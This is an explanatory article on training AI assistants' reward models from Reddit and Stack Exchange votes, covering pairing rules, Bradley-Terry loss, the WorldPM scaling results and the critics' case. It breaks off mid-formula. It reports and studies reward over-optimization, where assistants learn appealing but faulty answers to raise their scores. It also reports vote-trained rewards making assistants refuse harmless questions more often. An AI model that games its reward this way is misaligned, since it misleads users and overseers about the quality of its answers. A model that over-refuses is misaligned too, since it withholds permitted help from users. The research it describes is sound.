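# Risks of Training AI Assistants on What Online Communities Upvote

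## How forum votes become a reward for an assistant

On Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, people post questions, other people answer, and readers vote the answers up or down. The votes help later readers find the better answers. They also create a public record, with many millions of entries, of which answers to a question people liked more. Developers of AI assistants use this record because training an assistant requires a measure of how good its answers are, and paying people to judge answers one at a time is slow and expensive.

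An assistant starts as a language model, a program trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This teaches the program to continue text, but not necessarily to answer questions well. Developers therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the program writes answers, a second model grades them, and training makes the high-graded answers more likely. If the grades are based on forum votes, the assistant drifts toward the kinds of answers that forum readers upvote.

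Researchers disagree about what that is. Some regard votes as good data that happens to exist in bulk. Others suspect that votes reward length, confidence, jokes and agreement with the crowd at least as much as they reward being right. There is also a view in between, on which the result depends on the choice of forum and on how developers count. All of them are arguing about the same piece of machinery, which has five steps:

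1. Developers collect a forum's questions, answers and vote counts.
2. For each question they pick two answers and label the one with the better count as preferred. This is a preference pair.
3. They train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, so that preferred answers score higher.
4. They continue training the reward model on a smaller set of comparisons from instructed raters, experts or AI judges. This is curated fine-tuning.
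5. They use the reward model to train or steer the policy, meaning the assistant model that actually writes the answers.

### Turning votes into pairs

Turning vote counts into preferences requires deciding which answers to compare, what to do with an answer that the asker marked as accepted, and how to treat answers that had more time to collect votes. Published methods differ on each point.

The earliest large attempt came from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) scored each Stack Exchange answer as log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with a negative count scored −1, so "upvotes" here must mean upvotes minus downvotes. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 1 vote to 3 adds as much to the score as going from 127 to 255. For each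 question, they then sampled two answers with different scores, skipping questions that had no such pair, which left 5.8 million training pairs.

For Reddit they used a simpler method. They paired comment threads that were identical except for the final comment, and labeled the thread whose final comment had more upvotes as better. This gave 1.1 million pairs, all from a list of subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they believed had the best data. The list includes AskHistorians and askscience, but also Showerthoughts and tifu, where people recount their own blunders.

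Neither rule deals with timing. More readers see an early comment, so it tends to collect more votes whatever its quality. To address this, Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) using only pairs in which the higher-scoring comment was posted later, so a head start cannot explain its higher score. They also required each comment to have at least one net upvote and the post a score of at least 10, and they excluded edited posts and comments by moderators or by the person who asked. The resulting dataset has 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, most of them for asking experts questions.

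The largest published effort, *WorldPM* from Alibaba's Qwen team, returns to plain vote counts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled two answers with different net votes, counting the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote, and gathered about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. Even there, much of the raw data was unusable because most posts have only one reply and many replies have no votes.

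An invented Stack Exchange thread shows how much the rule matters. Someone asks why a script keeps running out of memory. Answer A appears after ten minutes and ends with 12 net votes. Answer B appears two hours later and ends with 11, and the asker accepts it. Answer C appears the next day and ends with 14. Answer D appears a week later and ends with −1.

Under the 2021 formula, A scores 4 (log2 of 13 is 3.7, which rounds to 4), B scores 5 (3.6 rounds to 4, plus 1 for acceptance), C scores 4 and D scores −1. Under the *WorldPM* count, the scores are 12, 12, 14 and −1. The Stanford rule uses only net votes and posting times. It was first applied to Reddit, and Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor dataset, also includes Stack Exchange. The table gives the preferred answer for each pair.

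| Pair | Askell and colleagues | Stanford rule | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | no pair | no pair (tie) |
| A and C | no pair (tie) | C | C |
| B and C | B | C | C |
| A and D | A | no pair | A |
| B and D | B | no pair | B |
| C and D | C | no pair | C |

The recipes contradict each other on B and C because they weigh the acceptance mark differently. Where acceptance adds one point on a base-2 logarithmic scale, it amounts to doubling the vote count, so the asker's approval is worth roughly a dozen votes from strangers for an answer with 11 votes and about a hundred for an answer with 100. In *WorldPM* it is always worth one vote. This choice determines how much the asker's judgment counts relative to the audience's.

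The Stanford rule has a drawback, which is that it leaves out weak answers that arrive late. Answer D is plainly the worst of the four, yet it appears in no pair because it was posted last and outscored none of the others. The winner of a pair is almost always the later comment, so a reward model could in principle learn to favor signs of lateness, such as a reference to what others have already said. The rule also doesn't remove herding. Reddit shows scores publicly, and the Stanford team cautions that a high score itself attracts more upvotes.

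### From pairs to a score

A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. To train it they need a link between two scores and a preference, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

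If A scores 1.0 higher than B, the model predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3.0 gives about 95%.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual winner:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner)))

The loss is 0.31 with a gap of 1.0 in the right direction, 0.69 with no gap, and 1.31 with a gap of 1.0 in the wrong direction. Each training step adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over a batch of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

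The formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 50 to every answer's score would change no prediction, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also does not include the vote margin, so once developers have paired two answers, 14 votes against 12 counts exactly as much as 1,400 against 12.

More importantly, the loss depends on which answer won, but not on why. Suppose longer answers win 60% of the pairs that are otherwise evenly matched. The loss is then lowest when the reward model scores the longer answer about 0.4 higher, because a gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. A correct answer that wins 60% of the time gets the same advantage. If voters respond to both length and correctness, the reward model combines them into one score, and the effect of each can't be recovered from that score.

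The method is old but still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained with the same objective on human preference pairs.

### Pretraining on votes, then curated fine-tuning

Developers who use forum votes rarely train on them alone. Askell and colleagues proposed a sequence that later work has mostly kept: ordinary language-model training, then a long stage on forum pairs, then a short stage on the comparisons the developer cares about. They named the middle stage preference-model pretraining ("preference model" is another name for a reward model). Forum pairs come in millions, while good human comparisons came in thousands or tens of thousands. A reward model that had already learned to judge answers in general might need fewer of those human comparisons.

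Their own training mix was about 70% Stack Exchange. The rest was Reddit and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, where the "better" text was the page after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism. They recast each pair as two good-or-bad judgments, a form that carried over better to later tasks, and then trained on the data once. For the final stage, they cut the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, to a tenth of what it was in the forum stage.

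Alongside the preference loss, the researchers trained the model to predict the text of the better answer word by word. When they left this out, pretraining on pairs helped only while curated examples were very few. With more examples, the reward model did worse than one with no forum stage. They guessed that the preference loss alone tends to make the model rely on trivial features, such as text length and how often particular words occur, but they did not test this directly. Still, the result is an early sign, from people who favored the method, that raw vote pairs can teach shortcuts.

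The imbalance between the two stages has grown since. The Qwen team released a version of its model called WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback. According to *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), it was trained on 15 million forum pairs and then on 100,000 pairs from a curated collection called UltraFeedback, or 150 forum pairs for every curated one.

Curated data varies a good deal. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on HelpSteer3, in which professional annotators write a rationale for each pair of responses. It also uses a set of programming pairs whose makers planted bugs in working programs and removed telltale signs, such as error comments, so that a reward model cannot identify the better version by its style. Forums have no equivalent process for removing such signs.

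### From a score to an assistant's behavior

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most often used n = 16 when they collected data this way, and the Qwen team used 64 in some of its tests. By the reward model's scores, the best of 16 answers falls on average at about the 94th percentile of the policy's normal output, and the best of 64 at about the 98th.

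Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The developers sample answers, score them, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, this could push the policy into strange text that happens to score well. So they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new policy, old policy)

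KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution. Writing p₀(y) for the old policy's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, and p₁(y) for the best possible new one:

p₁(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula for p₁ into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(p, p₁) for any policy p. The first term is fixed and the second is never positive, so the optimum is p = p₁, which makes the second term zero.

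The ideal new policy is the old policy with every answer reweighted by exp(reward/β). An answer that the old policy would never give still has zero probability. For any two answers it might give, the odds are multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards, so a smaller β favors the higher-scoring answer much more strongly. If the old policy is equally likely to give two answers whose rewards differ by 1.0, the new policy at β = 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, which matches the voters' own split. At β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time.

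The same process amplifies small preferences. A reward gap of 0.1 reflects a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%, which a reader of the forum would hardly notice. At β = 0.05, that gap multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by more than seven. A slight preference among voters can therefore become a fixed habit in the assistant, even if the reward model has measured that preference perfectly.

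Bai and colleagues set their penalty coefficient to 0.001 and remarked that the penalty might not be needed at all. With the divergence typically below 100, it subtracted less than 0.1 points from the policy's reward. At such a setting, the formula's end point would put nearly all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Their policy didn't reach that point mainly because training stopped well before it. Wang and colleagues used a variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, then grades each by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's spread. If all the answers score nearly alike, that division magnifies the small differences between them.

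Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward, then trains the policy directly on the pairs. *LLUMI* (2026) applied DPO to an assistant that drafts supportive replies to mental health posts on Reddit. The first round used 4,390 pairs based on Reddit votes, some of which compared a top-voted human comment with a reply from the model. The second round used human evaluations. The larger systems follow the same order, with votes first and instructed judgment afterward.

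Developers no longer rely on reward models for everything an assistant does. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can now often check answers in mathematics and code by rule, and that they increasingly check factual claims by looking them up. Wang and colleagues still consider a learned reward indispensable where no one can write an accurate rule. If they are right, rewards trained on votes matter most on the questions where developers would find it hardest to notice that the assistant had learned something wrong.

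### Votes, thumbs-up and paid comparisons

Forum votes are quite different from other human feedback, both in who judges and in what they judge. The voter usually did not ask the question, is reading something a person wrote, can often see the running tally, and follows nobody's instructions. Many readers never vote.

A thumbs-up in a chat window comes from the person who asked, and it rates an answer the assistant wrote for that person, usually with no second answer beside it. Stack Exchange's acceptance mark is the closest forum equivalent, which is one reason to watch how much weight developers give it. A reward built on thumbs-up can favor flattering the individual, while one built on votes tends to favor answers that suit the readership's taste.

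Paid raters follow instructions, which makes their judgments more controlled than forum votes. The crowdworkers whom Bai and colleagues hired talked with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The researchers told them explicitly that lying isn't helpful. Even so, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, and they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A programmer on Stack Exchange who follows a dead link may well downvote the answer. Comparisons from paid raters fit the assistant's job more closely than votes do, but whether they are also more accurate depends on who the raters are and what they have time to check.

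### Who trains on votes

Anthropic and Alibaba have documented the practice in the most detail. Anthropic's 2021 work tested forum pretraining only on reward models, and Bai and colleagues then used it for reward models that were used to train assistants. Alibaba's Qwen team used its forum-trained model in the company's internal RLHF pipeline and reported gains. Meta, in *Llama 2* (2023), included the Stanford pairs among the benchmarks for its reward models. The data is also freely available outside these companies. *StackExchange Paired*, a public dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers at most ten pairs per question, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) runs alignment experiments on four of the Stanford subreddits, including askbaking and askphilosophy.

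It is not publicly known how many of the assistants now in use have forum votes somewhere in their reward, and there is little evidence about most commercial ones. The Qwen team wrote in 2025 that AI developers had rarely used forum votes effectively at scale, but that can only cover published work.

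## The case for training on forum votes

Advocates of training on forum votes point out that the votes come from millions of unpaid people, most of whom came to the page because the question interested them. Paid raters, by contrast, see two answers that a company chose to show them. Advocates accept that any single vote may be careless, but they argue that a large enough model, trained on enough votes, will learn what the votes have in common, and that its early biases will shrink in the process.

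Alibaba's Qwen team has made this argument most fully, in the documentation for its released reward model, *WorldPM-72B*. The team answers two objections. The first is that a preference label carries very little information, since it records only which of two answers won. The team replies that predicting the next word also looks like a narrow task, yet a program has to learn the rules of a language to do it well. Likewise, the team argues, a reward model that could predict 90% of forum preferences would need a broad grasp of what people value. The second objection is that votes are noisy. The team replies that votes are real choices by real people, so they follow some logic, which a strong model may find even where no individual reader can see it. Qwen concludes that more data can help even when the training signal is sparse and imprecise, as long as the signal is reasonable and hard to predict.

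The reply about noise is difficult to test. Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to score Stack Exchange pairs, then sorted the pairs by whether the scores agreed with the votes. Reward models trained on the agreed pairs did well on standard tests, and those trained on the disputed pairs did about as badly as the others did well. On RewardBench, a common test for reward models, one model trained on disputed pairs scored 16%, nearly the mirror image of the 85% that the agreed pairs produced. The experiment can't show that the disputed votes are genuine preferences that point the other way, though the researchers interpret them as such and advise against discarding them as noise. The sorting guarantees that every agreed label matches the existing reward model's choice and every disputed label reverses it, so random labels sorted the same way would have produced much the same results.

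Other researchers are still pursuing the approach. *KARMA* (2026) describes a reward model built from about 80,000 Reddit posts and 400,000 comments across 14,000 communities. It treats a comment as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of its parent's, which adjusts for community size. However, the evidence for scale comes mainly from the Qwen team's results.

### What happens as data and models grow

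Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on their 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They chose that site after comparing it with Reddit and Quora. They used each pair only once per model. During training, they measured the loss (lower is better) on test pairs from outside Stack Exchange.

There are three kinds of tests. Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains an error, strays off topic or leaves something out. Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Subjective tests have no answer key, and their labels come from visitors to Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare two chatbots' replies), trained annotators or OpenAI's GPT-4.

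| Tests | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | loss falls | loss falls | loss falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | no set improves | two improve slightly, some get worse | all improve |
| Subjective (3 sets) | no downward trend | no downward trend | no downward trend |

On the adversarial tests, the loss fell as a power law, which means that every doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor:

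loss = b × N^(−a)

Here N is the number of training pairs, and a and b are constants. If a were 0.1, each doubling of N would cut the loss by about 7%, and halving the loss would take about a thousand times as much data. The loss falls predictably, but each further reduction of the same size takes more data than the last. When a reward model gives high scores to polished but faulty answers, policies trained against it often learn to produce them. Wang and colleagues infer that this weakness in the reward model may come from too little training data, in which case more votes would help fix it.

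Results on the objective tests depended on model size. The 7B model improved a little on basic programming problems and on following precise instructions, but got worse on harder sets such as GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Only the 72B model improved on everything. This is probably the most encouraging result for advocates, because a large model trained only to predict votes moved toward correct answers even though nobody had labeled the forum pairs for correctness. The knowledge presumably came from its earlier language training, and the votes taught it to score answers accordingly. The result also means that a small vote-trained reward model is a poor guide to what a large one will do.

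On the subjective tests, the loss leveled off early or even rose, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B model. The Qwen researchers attribute much of this to the tests. People and AI judges often prefer longer, more heavily formatted answers, while the reward model relied less on these features as it grew. The researchers also note that a subjective judgment averages many qualities, so losses on some can cancel gains on others.

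One of their examples shows how a human label can be wrong. Someone asked two chatbots whether, if a divides b and c divides d, a + c must divide b + d. One reply gave a false proof that it must. The other gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The person preferred the false proof. The vote-trained reward model scored the false proof −1.84 and the correct reply 0.76, a gap that corresponds to 93% confidence in the correct reply. This case was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often the human label, rather than the model, is wrong.

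Best-of-n selection gave similarly mixed results. The reward model picked from 256 answers per prompt written by a 7B assistant, and an AI judge assessed its picks. The 72B reward model's picks kept improving on Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, until it had trained on about 10 million pairs, but they peaked at 0.6 million pairs, or 4% of the data, on Alpaca Eval, where the judge chooses the output that people would like best.

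In the 72B run, the training loss suddenly dropped at about 12.6 million pairs. At the same moment the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model, spiked and then settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had discovered a more general representation of preferences. No pair appeared twice, so repetition can't explain the drop. But this is one event in one run, and a shift in the incoming data or a quirk of the optimization could look the same. The drop also came too late to explain most of the benefit. When the researchers fine-tuned versions of the model saved at 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, the 5 million version already showed substantial gains.

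### Votes from the mathematics board alone

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 7B reward model only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board and compared it with one trained on 800,000 pairs from the whole site. The two scored within 3 points of each other on five general benchmarks. Their accuracy in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, on any topic, was 62.9% and 62.8%, compared with 60.2% for ArmoRM, an established open reward model. Votes from the programming board worked about as well as those from the mathematics board.

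The researchers conclude that human preferences are largely independent of subject matter. If so, developers could collect votes on the boards where people vote most carefully and apply the result to every subject. But a more modest explanation is that voters on every board reward clear, relevant and complete answers. A reward model that had learned little more than this would transfer between boards just as well. The boards also belong to one site, with shared rules and customs, so their agreement is better evidence about Stack Exchange than about people in general.

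### Training an assistant with the result

High scores on reward-model tests matter only if the reward models produce better assistants. To check whether they do, Wang and colleagues trained two 72B reward models on Alibaba's preference data, only one of which started from WorldPM, the model already trained on forum votes. They then used each to train QwQ-32B, the company's reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. The table shows the assistant's scores on the company's internal tests.

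| Internal test | Without vote pretraining | With vote pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Code | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| Open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 |

Scores on public tests changed less. Arena Hard rose from 91.1 to 93.1, while Alpaca Eval and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, barely changed. Scores on both were already high, leaving little room for improvement.

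Code improved most, but the gain in creative writing matters more to the dispute, because no rule can check whether a story is good. That gain suggests that votes can help in subjective work, even though the subjective tests showed no trend. However, the internal tests follow the Arena Hard method, so the scores reflect an AI judge's opinion, and the team reports one figure per test without measuring how much it would vary between runs. Both reward models were also trained on the company's curated data, so the experiment supports using votes as a first stage of training but doesn't show what votes would do alone.

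### Natural choices and conscious labels

Wang and colleagues end by arguing that, on matters of taste and judgment, a handful of raters following written instructions will pass on their own idea of a good answer. In their view, people don't fully understand their own preferences, so asking them to label answers captures only the preferences they can explain. The choices people make when nobody is asking should be a better guide.

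Evidence from outside the company supports part of this. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million recorded judgments on 2.8 million texts, including votes on mathematics answers and Reddit stories. They predicted which texts people had favored either by having a language model apply written criteria to each text or by training a model directly on the texts and the outcomes. The directly trained model did better in every field they studied, and its relative advantage was largest for community votes. For Reddit stories, the written criteria scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the trained model scored 0.79.

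Votes therefore contain information that a list of criteria misses, but some of it is unrelated to quality. As Spangher and colleagues corrected for such cues, the trained model's score on the stories fell toward 0.73, which removes about half of its lead. They do not claim that the remainder is unspoken expertise. When two people examined texts that the trained model rated much higher than the criteria did, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a fresh idea, which an assistant could usefully learn. But a model can also predict votes better by learning a crowd's bad habits, and a prediction score doesn't distinguish those from useful qualities.

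The argument also fits poorly with the Qwen team's own results. More votes helped most on questions with right answers, where developers least need a learned reward. They brought no steady improvement on subjective tests, where the team considers a learned reward indispensable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say progress on subjective tests depends more on better ways of collecting and modeling preferences than on more data. They also recommend curated fine-tuning before use, which brings back the conscious labels they distrust.

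### What scale does not fix

The evidence that biases shrink with scale covers only a few biases. Wang and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data relied less on length and Markdown formatting (lists, headers and bold text), but they could not control for other influences, including emotional preferences and cultural tendencies. More data can correct a reward model that favors length more than the voters do, but it can't remove a taste the voters share, because a model that predicts their votes perfectly will have learned that taste.

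Safety results were mixed. The tests include requests that are harmful and others that only sound harmful, such as a question about weapons in a video game. On the harmful requests, the loss fell and then leveled off. On the harmless ones, it rose late in training, which the researchers interpret as growing caution. They suggest that talk of game weapons might contain knowledge that applies to real ones, but they didn't test this. A policy trained on such a reward could refuse reasonable questions more often. On a separate harmlessness test, the loss fell for the 1.5B model, stayed flat for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model, which did best on objective questions.

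Votes have also lost some of their advantage in price and quantity. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having GPT-4o label 340,000 preference pairs would cost about $726. At that rate, labeling WorldPM's 15 million pairs would cost about $32,000, which is little for a company that trains 72B models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI judgment to curate preference data for the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Fan and colleagues put the size of that data at 26 million pairs. Votes remain a cheap source of human choices, but developers no longer need them just to reach this scale.

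### How much of the benefit comes from the votes

A reward model trained on 15 million forum pairs also processes about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of questions and answers. Some of its improvement might come from exposure to that text, or from practice at comparing texts, regardless of which answers got more votes.

Fan and colleagues tested how well a reward model can learn without votes or other labels. They cut mathematical web pages into passages and split each passage into an opening and a continuation. They trained the reward model to score the true continuation above continuations from other passages, using the same Bradley-Terry loss that developers use for votes. After training on only 11 million tokens, a 3B model gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. It gained up to 16.1 points on mathematics and up to 5.4 on safety.

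This weakens the conclusion drawn from the mathematics board. Here too, training on mathematics improved scores on other subjects, but without using anyone's preferences. The text included some forum material, since one sample the researchers print is a question-and-answer thread about physics, but the training did not use vote counts.

The gains started from a low base, however. The 3B model finished at 36.2 on RewardBench 2, while a model of the same size trained on curated pairs scored 74.7. On the original RewardBench, the best text-trained model, with 7B parameters, reached 73.8, while the 7B model that Wang and colleagues trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs reached 84.4. This suggests that votes add something, but the comparison is loose because the vote-trained model was trained on more than a hundred times as much text, and Wang and colleagues did not strictly follow the benchmark's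 protocol.

Fan and colleagues also ran a control that helps in judging results of this kind. They trained a small assistant by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. When they used the same reward model without any reward training, accuracy still rose to 39.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on that training. The QwQ-32B experiment avoids this problem because both of its reward models had trained on preference data.

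Another vote-free method has done better. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* describes a reward model that first learns to tell whether two answers came from the same language model. Its loss also fell as a power law, so that pattern is not unique to votes. All four assistants tested did better when trained with its 7B version than with a fine-tuned 72B WorldPM. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3 with the 7B model, and to 49.6 with WorldPM. The comparison was uneven, since the 7B model could use a reference answer while scoring. WorldPM still beat the four other conventional reward models on average, though it was much larger than any of them.

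None of these experiments isolates the effect of the votes. Wang and colleagues compared a reward model trained on forum pairs with one that wasn't, so the models differed both in whether they had learned from votes and in how much text they had trained on. A fairer comparison would add a third model, trained on the same Stack Exchange threads but with each real answer paired with an answer to a different question. If the vote-trained model still outperformed that one, it would be much easier to attribute the difference to the votes.

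## The case that votes reward the wrong things

Critics of training on forum votes can accept most of what the Qwen team found. A reward model trained on 15 million vote pairs probably learns a lot about what makes an answer good. Critics worry about what else it learns, and about what happens when developers train an assistant to get higher scores from it. Their argument has four premises, in which "quality" means correctness and usefulness, and "audience appeal" means anything else that raises an answer's votes.

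| Premise | Kind of claim | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A vote records an onlooker's reaction to an answer, not a check of it | Partly a fact about how forums work, partly empirical (some voters do check) | Do votes track correctness? |
| The reaction mixes quality with audience appeal | Empirical | Length, confidence and humor; Agreement with the majority view and political slant |
| A reward model learns the mixture | Follows from the training loss, but how lasting the lesson is remains empirical | Does curated fine-tuning remove what the votes taught? |
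| A policy trained on that reward model raises whichever part is cheapest to raise | Partly arithmetic, partly empirical | What models do when trained for audience approval |

Some evidence suggests that votes favor some useful qualities and penalize others. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analyzed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, adjusting for the author's reputation, the timing and the community. Each standard deviation increase in clarity and readability raised the odds of a high score by about 40%, while tentative wording lowered them. Clarity is part of being useful, but a hedge is often the most accurate part of an answer. The study covers posts rather than replies, and it assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the votes.

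Audiences also differ in what they reward. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while annotators in two curated datasets mark them down. A joke would therefore raise a response's reward in training based on Reddit users' preferences and lower it in training based on either curated dataset.

Quality and appeal can be hard to separate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length carried the most weight in people's ratings of AI answers, although the survey of their priorities hadn't mentioned it. But people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, so longer answers may have been better for some of the others. The critics' argument still holds if only part of length's effect is unrelated to quality.

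A reward model's training loss cannot distinguish between the reasons an answer won, and length is easy to learn. Very early in training, Wang and colleagues' reward model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. The second figure improved slowly, and throughout training the model's choices tracked length more closely than the voters' choices did.

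### What selection does to a mixed score

The claim about the cheapest part can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus its appeal, and that the two are independent and normally distributed across the answers an assistant might give. Write q for the spread (standard deviation) of quality and a for the spread of appeal. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 selection gives:

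gain in quality = 1.77 × q² / √(q² + a²)

gain in appeal = 1.77 × a² / √(q² + a²)

If both spreads are 1, each part gains 1.25. Half of the total gain is in appeal, but the answers are still much better than before.

Now suppose the candidates differ little in quality, with q = 0.3 and a = 1. Quality rises by only 0.15 and appeal by 1.69, whereas choosing on quality alone would have raised quality by 0.53. The voters' tastes and the weight that the reward model gives to quality are the same as before, but the candidates are now more alike in quality, so appeal accounts for most of the difference in their scores.

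This happens with competent assistants, and more often the better they are. If someone asks why a script keeps running out of memory and all 16 answers find the leak, the reward model ranks them by tone, length and confidence instead. On hard problems, where some answers are right and others are wrong, quality still varies widely and the same reward is useful. That would fit the Qwen team's results, in which code improved most.

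Reinforcement learning divides its gains between quality and appeal in the same way. In this model, training with a drift penalty β raises quality by q²/β and appeal by a²/β, so with the spreads above, appeal rises 11 times as much as quality, whatever β is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports the emphasis on spread by showing that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly the same score, however accurate the model is. If answers differ mainly in appeal, appeal provides most of the variation that training needs.

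Real scores are not exactly normal, but this model is plausible. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude from their experiments that optimizing against a reward model closely resembles picking from a series of random normal draws using noisy comparisons.

### When the appealing answer is less true

So far, quality has always improved at least a little. That can change when truer answers tend to be less appealing, for example because the honest answer is "it depends" or contradicts what most of the forum's voters already believe. The table adds a correlation of −0.5 between quality and appeal.

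| Spread of quality | Spread of appeal | Correlation | Change in quality | Change in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | +0.15 | +1.69 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.88 | +0.88 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.12 | +1.69 |

In the last row, selection makes the answers worse, and choosing from 64 candidates instead of 16 does more damage, lowering quality by 0.16. Quality falls when the correlation is below −q/a, which is −0.3 here. When the spreads q and a are equal, that threshold is −1, and no correlation can be lower, so selection can't reduce quality. The same vote-trained reward model could therefore improve a weak assistant and harm a strong one on the same questions.

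How often the correlation is that negative on real questions is an empirical matter, and studies of vote accuracy bear on it directly.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

In this simple model, quality rises steadily or falls steadily. Researchers who optimize against real reward models often see quality improve for a while and then decline as the score keeps climbing, a pattern called over-optimization. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized assistant gets better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer reflects what the developers wanted.

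The general idea is older than AI assistants. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, which is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, all of which have counterparts on a forum:

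- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus something else, and selecting on it selects for both. The worked example above is a case of this.
- **Extremal:** a pattern that holds in the usual range fails outside it. Longer forum answers may generally be better, but an assistant can write answers far longer than any that voters saw.
- **Causal:** the measure rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Experts may sound confident because they know the subject, but sounding confident doesn't supply the knowledge.
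- **Adversarial:** the system being measured manipulates the measure.

The standard experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized answers against the small models and used the large one to measure true quality. The small models' scores kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. For best-of-n, true quality followed this curve:

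quality gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

Here α measures the early benefit and β the later harm (this β is not the drift penalty). For best-of-n, KL is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.90 at 16 samples, peaks at 1.00 at about 150, and falls to 0.66 at 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined more gently.

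Gao and colleagues point out that simple regressional error alone would never produce a decline, and they attribute the one they observed mainly to extremal error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimization in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. With these methods, smaller models also relied more on length.

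Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

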